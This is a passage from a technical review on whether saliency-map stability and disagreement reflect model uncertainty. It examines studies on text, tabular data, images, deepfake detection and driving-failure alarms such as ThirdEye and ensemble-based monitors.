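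The measure might be partly responsible, because average precision depends on how many words people marked. A random ranking scores about 0.29 on average if they marked one word in ten, and about 0.61 if they marked five in ten. If a model is less certain about texts with many marked words, even random maps would produce a positive correlation between uncertainty and average precision. On SemEval, the coefficients barely differ between saliency methods or between uncertainty estimates, as one would expect if a property of the texts produced them.

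Stability is also different from agreement with people about which words matter. A map that highlights "the" in every version of a sentence is stable but useless. A map can also change a great deal and still agree with people, if it moves from one word they marked to another.

Marjanović and colleagues measured stability separately, by correlating the map of each original text with the map of a copy in which they had altered 5% of the words. Writing words in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, disturbed most kinds of map. It also sharply lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 but raised its uncertainty little or not at all. Marjanović and colleagues propose that an unstable map can reveal problems that an overconfident uncertainty estimate misses. However, they compared averages for each type of noise and model, so their results do not show that the texts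 with the least stable maps were the ones that BERT got wrong.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of stability in text, *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They removed each word in turn to find the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence most, then perturbed the text and repeated the search. BERT's top word changed in 47.5% of all cases and in 47.1% of those where the label stayed the same, so label switches had almost no effect on the rate. For Llama 70B, a far larger model, the top word changed in 7.5% of the cases where the label stayed the same.

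Zhang and colleagues did not correlate these changes with uncertainty. High confidence could make an explanation look stable merely because of how ties are broken. If a model's probability stays at practically 1 whichever word is removed, all the words tie, and a fixed rule such as taking the leftmost word would pick the same word before and after many perturbations. Restricting the comparison to unchanged labels does not rule this out.

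### Ambiguous data and missing data

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They used ten small tabular datasets and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a row by looking at the seven most similar training rows. For the SHAP explanation $\phi(x)$ of each row $x$, they measured the greatest change relative to the size of the perturbation, using 30 nearby points $x'$:

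$$L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

A higher $L$ means a less robust explanation. For example, if moving a row by 0.05 changes its SHAP scores by 0.1, $L$ is at least 2.

In most cases $L$ rose with aleatoric uncertainty, so explanations were less robust where the classes overlap. With an estimate based on the seven neighbours, the correlation was 0.68 for an iris flower dataset but −0.31 for a small wine dataset (not the one Mikriukov and colleagues used). When Zhu and colleagues removed the 30% of rows with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the wine correlation rose to 0.52. They reason that aleatoric estimates are unreliable where training data is scarce.

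However, this filter weakened the correlation on five of the ten datasets when a random forest estimated the aleatoric uncertainty. The largest drop was on iris, from 0.56 to 0.17. Zhu and colleagues used epistemic uncertainty only as a filter and did not report how it correlates with robustness, so we cannot tell from their results which kind of uncertainty matters more.

They also looked at counterfactual explanations, using the most similar training row with a different label as the counterfactual. These rows were usually closer when aleatoric uncertainty was high, as expected near a decision boundary. An uncertain prediction can thus have both a fragile SHAP explanation and a nearby counterfactual.

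### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between Mikriukov and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues comes from differences in the source of the variation. SHAP has an exact algorithm for random forests that always gives the same scores for the same row, so the instability in the forest experiment came from the model's response to altered inputs. That response can depend on how close the input is to the decision boundary. In the repeated runs, the inputs never changed, and the variation depended on how many background rows SHAP drew and how close the features' scores were to each other.

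In experiments on tabular data, explanations were generally less stable when variance across a forest's trees (a measure of epistemic uncertainty) was high, when aleatoric uncertainty was high, and when predicted probabilities were near 0.5. All three conditions can occur near a decision boundary, so these experiments do not show that epistemic uncertainty has a special role in instability.

Data type matters because text and tables are perturbed differently. Adding a little noise to a wine's acidity leaves the same features in place, whereas deleting a word removes something the map could have highlighted. A review may also contain redundant evidence, as the photograph of two dogs did. The HateXplain and SemEval correlations concern agreement with people, so they do not contradict the stability results.

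How a network was trained also affects stability. According to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately perturbed examples, typically makes gradient-based maps more stable when the input changes. The maps can still change noticeably under perturbations that preserve the prediction. A difference in stability between two networks may therefore reflect their training more than their uncertainty.

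### What the image experiment shows

Mikriukov and colleagues also tested 100 photographs of healthy and diseased tomato leaves. They estimated the uncertainty of a convolutional network with Monte Carlo dropout, computed maps with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and compared clean and noisy maps by SSIM. Across seven noise levels, the correlation between mean uncertainty and mean SSIM was −1.0 for both methods.

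Like the main result for tables, this is a correlation between averages, and one of the seven noise levels was zero. With Integrated Gradients, some of the loss of similarity also comes directly from the noise, because the method multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a blank baseline. Noise in the pixels therefore changes the map even if the network is linear and its gradients are constant.

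The experiment establishes that uncertainty and map distortion rise together as photographs get noisier, but not that, at a given noise level, maps are less stable for leaves that the network is less sure about. A few examples suggest that they are. At the strongest noise, the leaves shown with low uncertainty kept an SSIM above 0.47, compared with about 0.3 for those with high uncertainty. To settle the question, researchers would have to correlate SSIM with uncertainty across many images at a single noise level, while holding the class of the map fixed.

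### From an average to a single decision

The claim about shifting heatmaps runs from the map to the decision: the map is unstable, so the network must be uncertain. Mikriukov and colleagues mostly reason in the other direction and use uncertainty to predict which explanations will be unstable. Their precision and recall figures for the random forest let us work out both. They count a SHAP ranking as stable if its tau is at least 0.7, and they pool ten noise levels:

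| | Wine | Bean | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable explanations, all predictions | 64% | 81% | 88% |
| Stable explanations, less uncertain half | 74% | over 99% | 100% |
| Stable explanations, more uncertain half | 55% | 63% | 75% |
| Share of unstable explanations in the more uncertain half | 63% | 99% | 100% |

On bean and rice, almost all unstable explanations belonged to predictions in the more uncertain half. This is again partly due to pooling, since strong noise both raises uncertainty and disturbs the explanation. Stable explanations were much less informative, because about four in ten also came from the more uncertain half. On wine, 63% of unstable explanations came from the more uncertain half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

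Even with a fairly high correlation, ranking explanations by uncertainty would put many pairs in the wrong order of robustness. The highest correlation Zhu and colleagues report between aleatoric uncertainty and fragile explanations is 0.68. If the two quantities followed a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling, the more uncertain of two randomly chosen rows would have the less robust explanation about 75% of the time. For a correlation of 0.4, the figure would be about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

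As with SSIM, no single cutoff suits every dataset. Among the most uncertain tenth of the forest's predictions, about 11% of the explanations were stable on the bean dataset, 33% on rice and 62% on wine.

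## Can several maps of one input be combined into an uncertainty estimate?

A researcher can get several saliency maps of one decision without perturbing the input by varying the class being explained or the network's weights. Disagreement between the maps is easy to compute at each pixel, but it is harder to tell whether it reflects uncertainty about the decision or only about the explanation. Networks can reach the same answer with equal confidence while relying on different parts of the image.

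### Varying the class

VOICE, short for "variance of induced contrastive explanations", keeps both the photograph and the network fixed. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *VOICE*, describe three steps:

1. Run the network once to obtain the predicted class, P.
2. For each class Q with a probability above 0.00001, compute the loss as if Q were the correct label, and backpropagate that loss through a method such as Grad-CAM in place of the class score. Each map highlights what separates P from Q.
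3. Stack the maps, take the variance at each pixel, and rescale the result into a single heatmap.

If $z_Q$ is the logit of class Q, the cross-entropy loss for Q is $-z_Q + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla J_Q = -\nabla z_Q + \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

The second term is the same for every Q, so it adds nothing to the variance. For plain gradient maps, VOICE therefore measures how much the classes' logit gradients differ at each pixel, and the probabilities only determine which classes pass the threshold. The same is true of Grad-CAM before it sets negative values to zero. Class logits can depend on a pixel in very different ways even when the network's confidence is high. Rescaling also discards the total amount of variance and keeps only its location.

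Prabhushankar and AlRegib summarise the heatmap in two numbers, an overlap and a signal-to-noise ratio. The overlap is the number of pixels bright in both the saliency map and the VOICE map, divided by the number bright in at least one. The signal-to-noise ratio is the VOICE map's mean divided by its standard deviation, so it is high when the variance is spread evenly over the picture.

They tested 500 photographs from ImageNet with six networks and four saliency methods. The signal-to-noise ratio was higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones in all 24 combinations, by about 6% to 26%. The overlap was higher in 22. These are the average overlaps for VGG-16 and for Swin, an image transformer that produced both exceptions:

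| Network and method | Correct | Wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 0.39 | 0.52 | +33% |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ | 0.39 | 0.55 | +40% |
| VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation | 0.03 | 0.05 | +50% |
| VGG-16, SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.45 | +46% |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.75 | +5% |
| Swin, Grad-CAM++ | 0.21 | 0.18 | −14% |
| Swin, Guided Backpropagation | 0.06 | 0.05 | −13% |
| Swin, SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.37 | +10% |

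Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute the Grad-CAM++ exception to stretching a 7 by 7 grid over the whole image, which creates spurious overlap. When they raised the threshold for counting a pixel as bright from 0.1 to 0.7, the difference went from −14% to +73%. Stretching cannot explain the other exception, Guided Backpropagation, because it computes its maps at full resolution.

The differences between correct and wrong predictions are consistent enough to take seriously, but they are between group averages. Prabhushankar and AlRegib do not report an AUROC for failure detection or compare decisions made with the same confidence. Wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence, which leaves more classes above the 0.00001 threshold. Some of the effect might come from the number of these classes, which can be counted from the probabilities without computing any maps.

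### Does VOICE track epistemic uncertainty?

The evidence that VOICE behaves like epistemic uncertainty comes mainly from CIFAR-10C, a set of 10,000 small photographs with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Prabhushankar and AlRegib compared the overlap and signal-to-noise ratio with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. The curves behaved similarly under blur and reduced contrast, but under JPEG compression they diverged for wrong predictions at the third and fourth strengths. This was the largest deviation among the 19 corruptions.

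Log-likelihood is a poor proxy for epistemic uncertainty, though. A network that correctly gives two equally likely labels a probability of 0.5 each has a log-likelihood of −0.69, although all of its uncertainty is aleatoric. The curves also connect averages at different corruption strengths, so, as in the tomato-leaf experiment, both quantities could simply vary with the noise level.

The results for one photograph of a spoonbill are less encouraging. As Prabhushankar and AlRegib added noise, log-likelihood fell, so a measure of uncertainty should have risen. But with Grad-CAM, the overlap gradually declined across the noise levels where VGG-16 still recognised the bird.

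An adversarial example is a better reason to look at the location of the variance. After an attack, VGG-16 classified a bull mastiff as a boxer. The Grad-CAM map still highlighted the dog, but the VOICE map moved from the area around the dog's highlighted features to the face of a cat in the same photograph. Prabhushankar and AlRegib acknowledge that their overlap measure is insufficient for such cases.

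### Varying the weights

Maps from several sampled or separately trained networks are closer to the usual idea of epistemic uncertainty, because they show how the map would change if the network had learned something slightly different. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) computes one map for each ensemble member or Monte Carlo dropout pass. It also uses DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of neurons, and Flipout, which draws weights from learned distributions. It then reports each pixel's mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

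Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro applied this to CIFAR-10 photographs, FER+ (a set of faces labelled by expression) and California house prices. On one image of a truck and one of a surprised face, Guided Backpropagation varied less than Integrated Gradients. On one housing record, LIME varied somewhat more than Guided Backpropagation for several columns, especially with the ensemble and DropConnect. They conclude that Guided Backpropagation gives highly confident explanations.

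Guided Backpropagation may produce similar maps across an ensemble because it depends little on the weights, as its failure in the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues suggests. Such a method would produce similar maps whether or not they were right.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also deleted pixels in order of their score and tracked the drop in the class score. A smaller area under this curve means that the map found the important pixels sooner. For Guided Backpropagation with an ensemble on CIFAR-10, the areas were:

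| Map used to order the pixels | Truck | Bird | Ship | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.69 |

The standard deviation did slightly better in nine of the ten classes, all but frogs. The networks' scores therefore seem to vary most at the pixels that matter most, probably because large scores have more room to vary. A bright area in the standard deviation map might simply be an important one. The coefficient of variation corrects for this, but it becomes unstable where the mean is near zero, as it is over much of a typical map.

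The spread also depends on how the researcher samples the weights. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the error in a sampled explanation into a bias from approximating the distribution of plausible weights and a sampling error from drawing a limited number of weights. Running more dropout passes reduces only the sampling error. The framework's error bound does not automatically cover the variance or the coefficient of variation, which need separate analysis.

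### Three models with one answer

Suppose an image has two pixels, both equal to 1, and each model's logit is a weighted sum of them. A map that multiplies each weight by its pixel then adds up to the logit. Here are two ensembles of three models, with probabilities for "yes":

| | Ensemble A: map | Logit | Probability | Ensemble B: map | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.98 | (4, 4) | 8 | 0.9997 |
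| Model 2 | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.98 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model 3 | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.98 | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Mean | (2, 2) | 4 | | (2, 2) | 4 | |
| Variance | (2.67, 2.67) | 0 | | (2.67, 2.67) | 10.67 | |

In ensemble A, all three models predict "yes" with the same probability, but the variance of their maps is high at each pixel. Ensemble B has the same variance at each pixel, but one of its models is undecided. The mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation of the maps are the same in both ensembles, so they don't distinguish a unanimous decision from a disputed one.

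Trained networks can agree on a class while their saliency maps differ. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026), Chen, Yu and Muttaqi sampled three sets of weights for a network that classifies faults in the mains voltage. All three networks correctly identified a signal as a combination of flicker and a sag (a temporary drop in voltage), with comparable entropy, but their maps differed on whether the flicker, the sag or both drove the decision. They also report that the spread of the maps increased with measurement noise and when a network trained on synthetic signals received field recordings. The spread can therefore respond to difficult conditions without measuring uncertainty about the class.

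What the pixel variances leave out is whether the pixels vary together. In ensemble A, a model that gives more weight to one pixel gives less to the other, so the differences cancel and the covariance is −2.67. In ensemble B, it is +2.67. If the scores in each map add up to the model's output $y$, and $R_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, then

$$\text{Var}(y) = \sum_i \sum_j \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)$$

This gives logit variances of 2.67 + 2.67 − 2(2.67) = 0 for ensemble A and 4(2.67), or about 10.67, for ensemble B. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) builds its method on this identity. One of its summaries gives each pixel the covariance between its score and the output, which is 0 for both pixels in ensemble A and 5.33 for both in ensemble B. This map describes uncertainty about the decision, but it requires scores that add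 up to the output. Grad-CAM maps lose that property when software removes their negative values and rescales the maps.

### Mapping an uncertainty that is already known

Other methods first measure the uncertainty of the decision and then show where in the image it arises. Jeong and colleagues do this with evidential deep learning, where the network outputs a belief for each class and a value for missing evidence, which together add up to 1. For one CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, the network gave 0.35 to "cat", 0.37 to "dog" and 0.28 to missing evidence.

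Let $b_k$ be the belief in class $k$ and $G_k$ that class's saliency map, scaled from 0 to 1. The map of missing evidence is $1 - \sum_k b_k G_k$. For the map of conflicting evidence, Jeong and colleagues take every pair of classes with beliefs above 0.1, multiply several terms for similarity and importance, and average over the pairs. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the product for one pair simplifies to

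$$\min(G_i, G_j) \times \frac{b_i + b_j}{2}$$

A pixel that scores 0.8 for both "cat" and "dog" has a conflict of 0.8 × 0.36, or 0.29. If its score for "dog" is 0.2 instead, the conflict is 0.07.

The formula for missing evidence can assign maximum uncertainty to an irrelevant background even when the decision is nearly certain. Suppose the network gives a belief of 0.99 to one class and no belief to any other. The brightest pixel in that class's saliency map then gets a missing-evidence score of 0.01, and every pixel with a saliency of zero gets a score of 1. The resulting map is the saliency map inverted.

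The conflict map works poorly when the evidence for two classes lies in different places. Jeong and colleagues show a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and a parachutist to a network that has no class for statues. The network assigns a belief of 0.47 to "parachute" and, because the statue resembles a spire, 0.33 to "church". The overall conflict is high (0.65), but the two saliency maps barely overlap, so the formula should produce a faint conflict map.

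Jeong and colleagues tested the maps on handwritten digits, house numbers, two sets of everyday photographs and brain scans of people with and without dementia. They deleted pixels from the highest score down and from the lowest score up, then compared the effects. With maps from FullGrad, a gradient method that also counts the contribution of the network's bias terms, the average difference across the five datasets was 0.44 for belief, −0.17 for missing evidence and 0.14 for conflicting evidence. They expected the negative sign because removing well-supported pixels should leave the network with less evidence. But an inverted saliency map would pass the same test, so the result is weak support for a separate map of missing evidence.

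The evidence for the conflict maps is even weaker. Only 5 digits and 33 brain scans had any conflicting evidence to analyse. Jeong and colleagues also restricted the deletion tests to correctly classified images, choosing up to 200 per class with the highest belief. Uncertainty maps are least needed for these images, and the tests cannot show whether the maps help to identify wrong decisions.

Work on deepfakes, which are images or videos with fabricated faces, uses a different kind of uncertainty map. Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, sample a detector's weights many times. Their Bayesian saliency map averages the Grad-CAM weights over the samples, so it contains no measure of disagreement. Their separate uncertainty map takes the gradient of the entropy $H$ of the averaged prediction. With two classes, real and fake, and an averaged probability $p$ for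 one of them, that gradient is

$$\nabla H = \log_2\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)\nabla p$$

The map is blank at $p = 0.5$, when the detector is most uncertain, because the logarithm is zero. The map shows which pixels would raise or lower the entropy if they changed slightly, which helps in investigating a decision but does not measure how uncertain it is. Kose and colleagues compared the maps by eye and found that the Bayesian saliency maps formed diffuse blobs in the middle of the face, while the uncertainty maps emphasised its outer regions.

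### What the maps cost

Unlike the highest class probability, which comes with the decision, these methods need extra forward passes, which compute an output, or backward passes, which compute gradients. For $M$ sampled networks, $K$ classes and $R$ classes above the VOICE threshold, one input needs:

| Method | What it describes | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the predictions | The decision | M | 0 |
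| Spread of gradient maps | The explanation | M | M |
| Covariance of gradient maps with the output | The decision | M | M |
| VOICE | Differences between the classes' maps | 1 | R |
| Missing and conflicting evidence | The decision, distributed over the image | 1 | K |
| Gradient of the averaged entropy | Which pixels affect the decision's uncertainty | M | M |

VOICE avoids training an ensemble, but on ImageNet $R$ can be as high as 1,000. Integrated Gradients also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a gradient at each step along its path. With 50 steps and 10 networks, it needs 500 backward passes, while measuring the spread of the predictions needs 10 forward passes.

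Occlusion needs no gradients, but it takes many forward passes. Chen and colleagues slide a window of 64 samples along the voltage signal, 8 samples at a time. A signal of 640 samples would have 73 window positions, so each network would run 74 times, including once on the original signal. With 30 sampled networks, the maps would take 2,220 passes, compared with 30 for the spread of the predictions. Sampling the weights takes comparatively little compute in their method, which converts a trained network into a distribution over weights without retraining it.

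Sampling can also reduce accuracy. When Kose and colleagues converted their detectors into Bayesian versions, EfficientNet's accuracy on real and fake videos from all five generators in their main dataset fell from 99.4% to 90.9%, while ResNet-18's rose from 94.1% to 95.3%. A user who wants only a warning about the decision can use the spread of the predictions without computing any maps. Neither Prabhushankar and AlRegib nor Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro tested whether disagreement between maps detects errors that this spread misses.

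## Can saliency maps warn that a driving network is about to fail?

In a driving simulator, alarms based on saliency maps sounded before nearly all of a small steering network's failures, but there were also many false alarms. A later study of the same recorded drives found that measuring disagreement among several networks gave better warnings with far less computation. The maps attracted interest because a network that steers from camera images usually outputs a single angle, with no class probabilities that could serve as a confidence score.

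### Two designs from 2019

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict the steering error of PilotNet, a steering network with five convolutional layers. The second network had the same architecture and took PilotNet's VisualBackProp map for each camera frame as input. An accurate network makes too few errors to learn from, so they used a weakly trained PilotNet to produce the maps.

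The data consisted of 54,000 frames from one front camera. Mohseni and colleagues counted an error above five degrees as unsafe and measured the share of unsafe frames that the second network caught. For comparison, they trained the same predictor on the camera images themselves:

| Steering wheel angle | Caught from saliency maps | Caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
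| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped a lot on gentle curves but not at all on the sharpest ones. Mohseni and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they give no false-alarm rate. The percentages mean little without one, because a predictor that flagged every frame would catch 100% of failures. PilotNet's error also grew with the curvature of the road, so the second network may have learned only to recognise bends, which are easy to see in a map that highlights the road's edges.

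The other design is meant to detect unfamiliar scenes rather than errors. In *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Their autoencoder compressed a VisualBackProp map of 60 by 160 pixels into 16 numbers, and was trained to maximise the SSIM between each map and its reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on maps from ordinary driving should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SSIM here measures how typical a map is. It doesn't measure attention distortion, because there is no perturbed copy of the input.

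The training images were street scenes from the Udacity dataset, which contains over 45,000 frames from real drives in Mountain View, California. The unfamiliar images came from a model car on an indoor track. On 500 test images of each kind, the average SSIM was about 0.7 for the streets and almost 0 for the track, and the method flagged every indoor image. It also distinguished street images with added noise from clean ones, though less sharply.

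The baseline was an earlier autoencoder that rebuilds the camera image and measures the mean squared error. Switching from camera images to saliency maps separated streets from track better, and switching from squared error to SSIM improved the separation again. Chen and colleagues conclude that the maps are necessary, but they did not report a test of SSIM on camera images, so the maps might add little once the loss is SSIM. An indoor track is also easy to detect because it looks nothing like a street. Chen and colleagues say they do not try to judge whether the steering angle is correct, because a network can steer correctly in an unfamiliar scene.

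### Choosing a threshold without examples of failure

An alarm needs a threshold, but failures are too rare and varied to collect in advance. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) set the threshold using only data from normal driving. Their tool, SelfOracle, applies an autoencoder to the camera images and does not use the steering network's internals. It became the usual baseline for later alarms.

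SelfOracle records the autoencoder's errors in normal conditions and fits them with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities. It sets the threshold at the value that only a chosen share of normal errors should exceed. In one of the paper's examples, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the mean error is 15/392, or about 0.038. The threshold is then about 0.056 for a false alarm rate of 5% and about 0.065 for a rate of 1%.

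Stocco and Calzana tested this in the Udacity simulator, because existing driving datasets contained no crashes. Over 72 simulations with three steering networks, SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. For one of the networks, Nvidia's small DAVE-2, SelfOracle raised false alarms in 4.2% of normal driving, close to the target, when it used the 5% threshold and the type of autoencoder that later studies adopted. In darkness, rain, snow and fog, it also raised alarms in 13.4% of the periods that were not followed by a failure, because the car often coped with conditions that were unfamiliar to the autoencoder.

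### How ThirdEye turns maps into alarms

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) applies the same kind of threshold to saliency maps. It computes a SmoothGrad map for every frame, using 20 noisy copies of the frame, and reduces each map to a number in one of three ways.

The first score is the average value of the map. Stocco and colleagues expected the map to be bright and concentrated on the lane markings in normal driving, and dimmer and more scattered before a failure. That change should lower the average. But ThirdEye raises an alarm when a score rises above its threshold, so the failures it caught with this score came after the average rose. The score may still be useful, but their reasoning doesn't explain why.

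The second score measures the change between consecutive frames and comes closest to attention distortion, with the next camera frame in place of a perturbed copy. For a map $h_t$ with $N$ values, the published formula is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{t,i} - h_{t-1,i}\big)$$

This equals the average of the new map minus the average of the old one, so increases and decreases can cancel out when the focus shifts. If a bright spot moves from the first of four pixels to the second, the differences are −1 and +1 and the score is 0. With absolute differences, it would be 0.5. The software probably uses absolute values, since Stocco and colleagues report that all their scores are positive. Even with absolute values, a map changes between frames simply because the car is moving, and SmoothGrad's random noise adds some further change.

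The third score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the maps from normal driving. The design is similar to that of Chen and colleagues, but it uses squared error instead of SSIM.

ThirdEye then compares the highest or the average score in each second of driving with the threshold. Using the highest score worked better. ThirdEye sets the threshold so that 5% of normal seconds should exceed it, which means a false alarm every 20 seconds on average, or about every 270 metres at the car's constant speed of 30 miles per hour.

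### Weather, darkness and faulty networks

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye on 349 failures in the Udacity simulator, where a failure means that the car leaves the track. About a third occurred in conditions that DAVE-2 had not seen in training. One set of these drives combined rain, snow or fog with changes in daylight, and a milder set varied only the strength of the weather. The rest occurred in sunny conditions with faulty versions of DAVE-2, which a mutation-testing tool had produced by imitating common development mistakes, such as wrong training labels or a poor learning rate.

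An alarm counted as correct if it sounded within a particular second before the failure. The researchers repeated the test for windows one, two and three seconds ahead. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of failures that had an alarm. These are the averages over the three windows, using the highest score in each:

| Score | Severe conditions: precision, recall | Mild weather: precision, recall | Faulty networks: precision, recall | All: precision, recall |
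|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the map | 39%, 90% | 44%, 78% | 82%, 100% | 55%, 89% |
| Change between frames | 30%, 100% | 34%, 96% | 69%, 100% | 44%, 99% |
| Reconstruction error of the map | 27%, 89% | 34%, 98% | 69%, 100% | 44%, 96% |
| SelfOracle | 23%, 87% | 23%, 98% | 48%, 74% | 31%, 86% |

ThirdEye predicted 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead. This headline result is the recall for change between frames in the earliest window. Precision there was 44%, so there were about 13 false alarms for every 10 correct alarms, and more than 23 in severe conditions.

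Stocco and colleagues combine the two measures in a score called $F_3$, which gives recall more weight because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm:

$$F_3 = \frac{10 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{9 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The paper reports an overall $F_3$ of 85% for ThirdEye and 57% for SelfOracle, an improvement of 49%. It probably overstates this gap. It lists an $F_3$ of 33% for SelfOracle in severe conditions, but the precision of 23% and recall of 87% it lists give 68%. Averaging over several weather conditions can cause a discrepancy, but the other eleven averages for the three sets of drives match the $F_3$ formula to within about seven points. If the correct figure is 68%, SelfOracle's overall score would be about 69% and ThirdEye's advantage would be about half as large.

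Recall for change between frames barely fell as the window moved back, from 100% one second before failure to 98% at three seconds. Stocco and colleagues suggest that a faulty network is relatively uncertain all the time. If so, the alarm may have sounded for much of the drive. The threshold was based on the healthy network's laps in sunny weather, and a faulty network's maps could exceed it everywhere on the track.

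An alarm that never stopped during a foggy drive would have perfect recall. It would also lose no precision if false alarms were counted in the normal laps, as the researchers describe. But they also describe measuring precision in the abnormal conditions, so it is unclear how much precision a constant alarm would have lost.

### Ensembles and dropout on the same drives

Stocco and colleagues did not compare ThirdEye with standard uncertainty estimates, which they considered too slow for use on the road. Two of them, Tonella and Stocco, later made that comparison with Grewal in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) and found the opposite. The three reused the recorded drives, this time with 265 failures, and measured uncertainty as the variance of the predicted steering angle, either across the members of a deep ensemble or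 across repeated passes with Monte Carlo dropout.

| Method | Precision | Recall | $F_3$ | $F_3$, severe conditions | $F_3$, mild weather | $F_3$, faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, change between frames | 24% | 88% | 66% | 66% | 47% | 84% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% | 92% | 76% | 57% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 76% | 71% | 67% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90% | 87% | 89% | 93% |
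| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 90% | 93% |

ThirdEye detected almost as many failures as the ensembles, but three quarters of its alarms were false, compared with 4% for the ensemble of 50 networks. ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than the ensembles, because it has to compute a new map for every image. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image and SelfOracle took 12.8. VisualBackProp, which needs no gradients, would presumably be much faster than SmoothGrad, but Grewal and colleagues did not test it.

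All the methods faced the same simulator, recordings and failures, and they monitored networks of the DAVE-2 design. They also shared the gamma-based procedure for setting thresholds and the rule of taking the highest score in each window. Three things differed:

- **The networks.** ThirdEye and SelfOracle used the trained networks from the earlier studies. Grewal and colleagues had to train new ones for the ensembles and for dropout, which required extra layers.
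- **The thresholds.** Each method appears at the threshold where it scored best. That was an expected false-alarm rate of 5% for ThirdEye, 1% for SelfOracle and dropout, and 0.1% for the ensembles.
- **The tuning.** Grewal and colleagues tried 63 dropout settings and 30 ensembles and reported the best three of each. They used one version of ThirdEye, the one that measures change between frames.

The last difference favours the uncertainty estimates, but it is unlikely to explain a 24-point gap between ThirdEye and an ensemble of only five networks. Dropout's lead over SelfOracle is only one point and is not statistically significant.

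SelfOracle and ThirdEye also swapped ranks compared with 2022. Grewal and colleagues attribute the changes in the two tools' scores to how they handled time. The recordings came from machines with different frame rates, so they calculated the number of frames per second for each recording instead of assuming 15. SelfOracle's stricter threshold probably helped it too. An advantage that depends on such details could easily disappear, though ThirdEye still did far better than SelfOracle on faulty networks (84% against 57%). This makes sense because SelfOracle uses only the camera image, and the road looks normal until a faulty network begins to steer the car off it.

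### Uncertain networks or unfamiliar scenes?

ThirdEye's threshold separates usual saliency maps from unusual ones, but a network's decision can be uncertain even in a familiar scene. Suppose that half the drivers in the training data turned 20 degrees left at a certain junction and the other half turned 20 degrees right. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to steer straight ahead, which may take the car off the road. Because the junction is familiar, its saliency map looks normal and ThirdEye raises no alarm. PilotNet had this kind of trouble at junctions, which Mohseni and colleagues attributed to the lack of navigation data.

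An ensemble would also miss this failure. All its members learn to steer straight ahead, so their predictions barely differ even though the aleatoric uncertainty is high. The variance of the predicted angle reflects only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the networks failed to learn and is high in fog and snow.

The tests with faulty networks raise another doubt about the ensembles, which may not have measured the uncertainty of the network that was steering. Grewal and colleagues kept only ensemble members that could drive several laps without a mistake, and they apparently ran them on recordings of drives by the faulty networks. If so, the disagreement shows how unfamiliar the images were to the healthy networks as the car drifted off course, which is still a useful warning. ThirdEye computed its maps from the faulty networks themselves.

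Grewal and colleagues had saliency maps and ensemble variances for the same frames, but they compared only the alarms. Correlating the maps with the variances frame by frame, at a fixed strength of fog, would show whether the maps change more when the ensemble is less certain. Without that analysis, ThirdEye's results are evidence that unusual maps often precede failures, but not that the maps reflect uncertainty.

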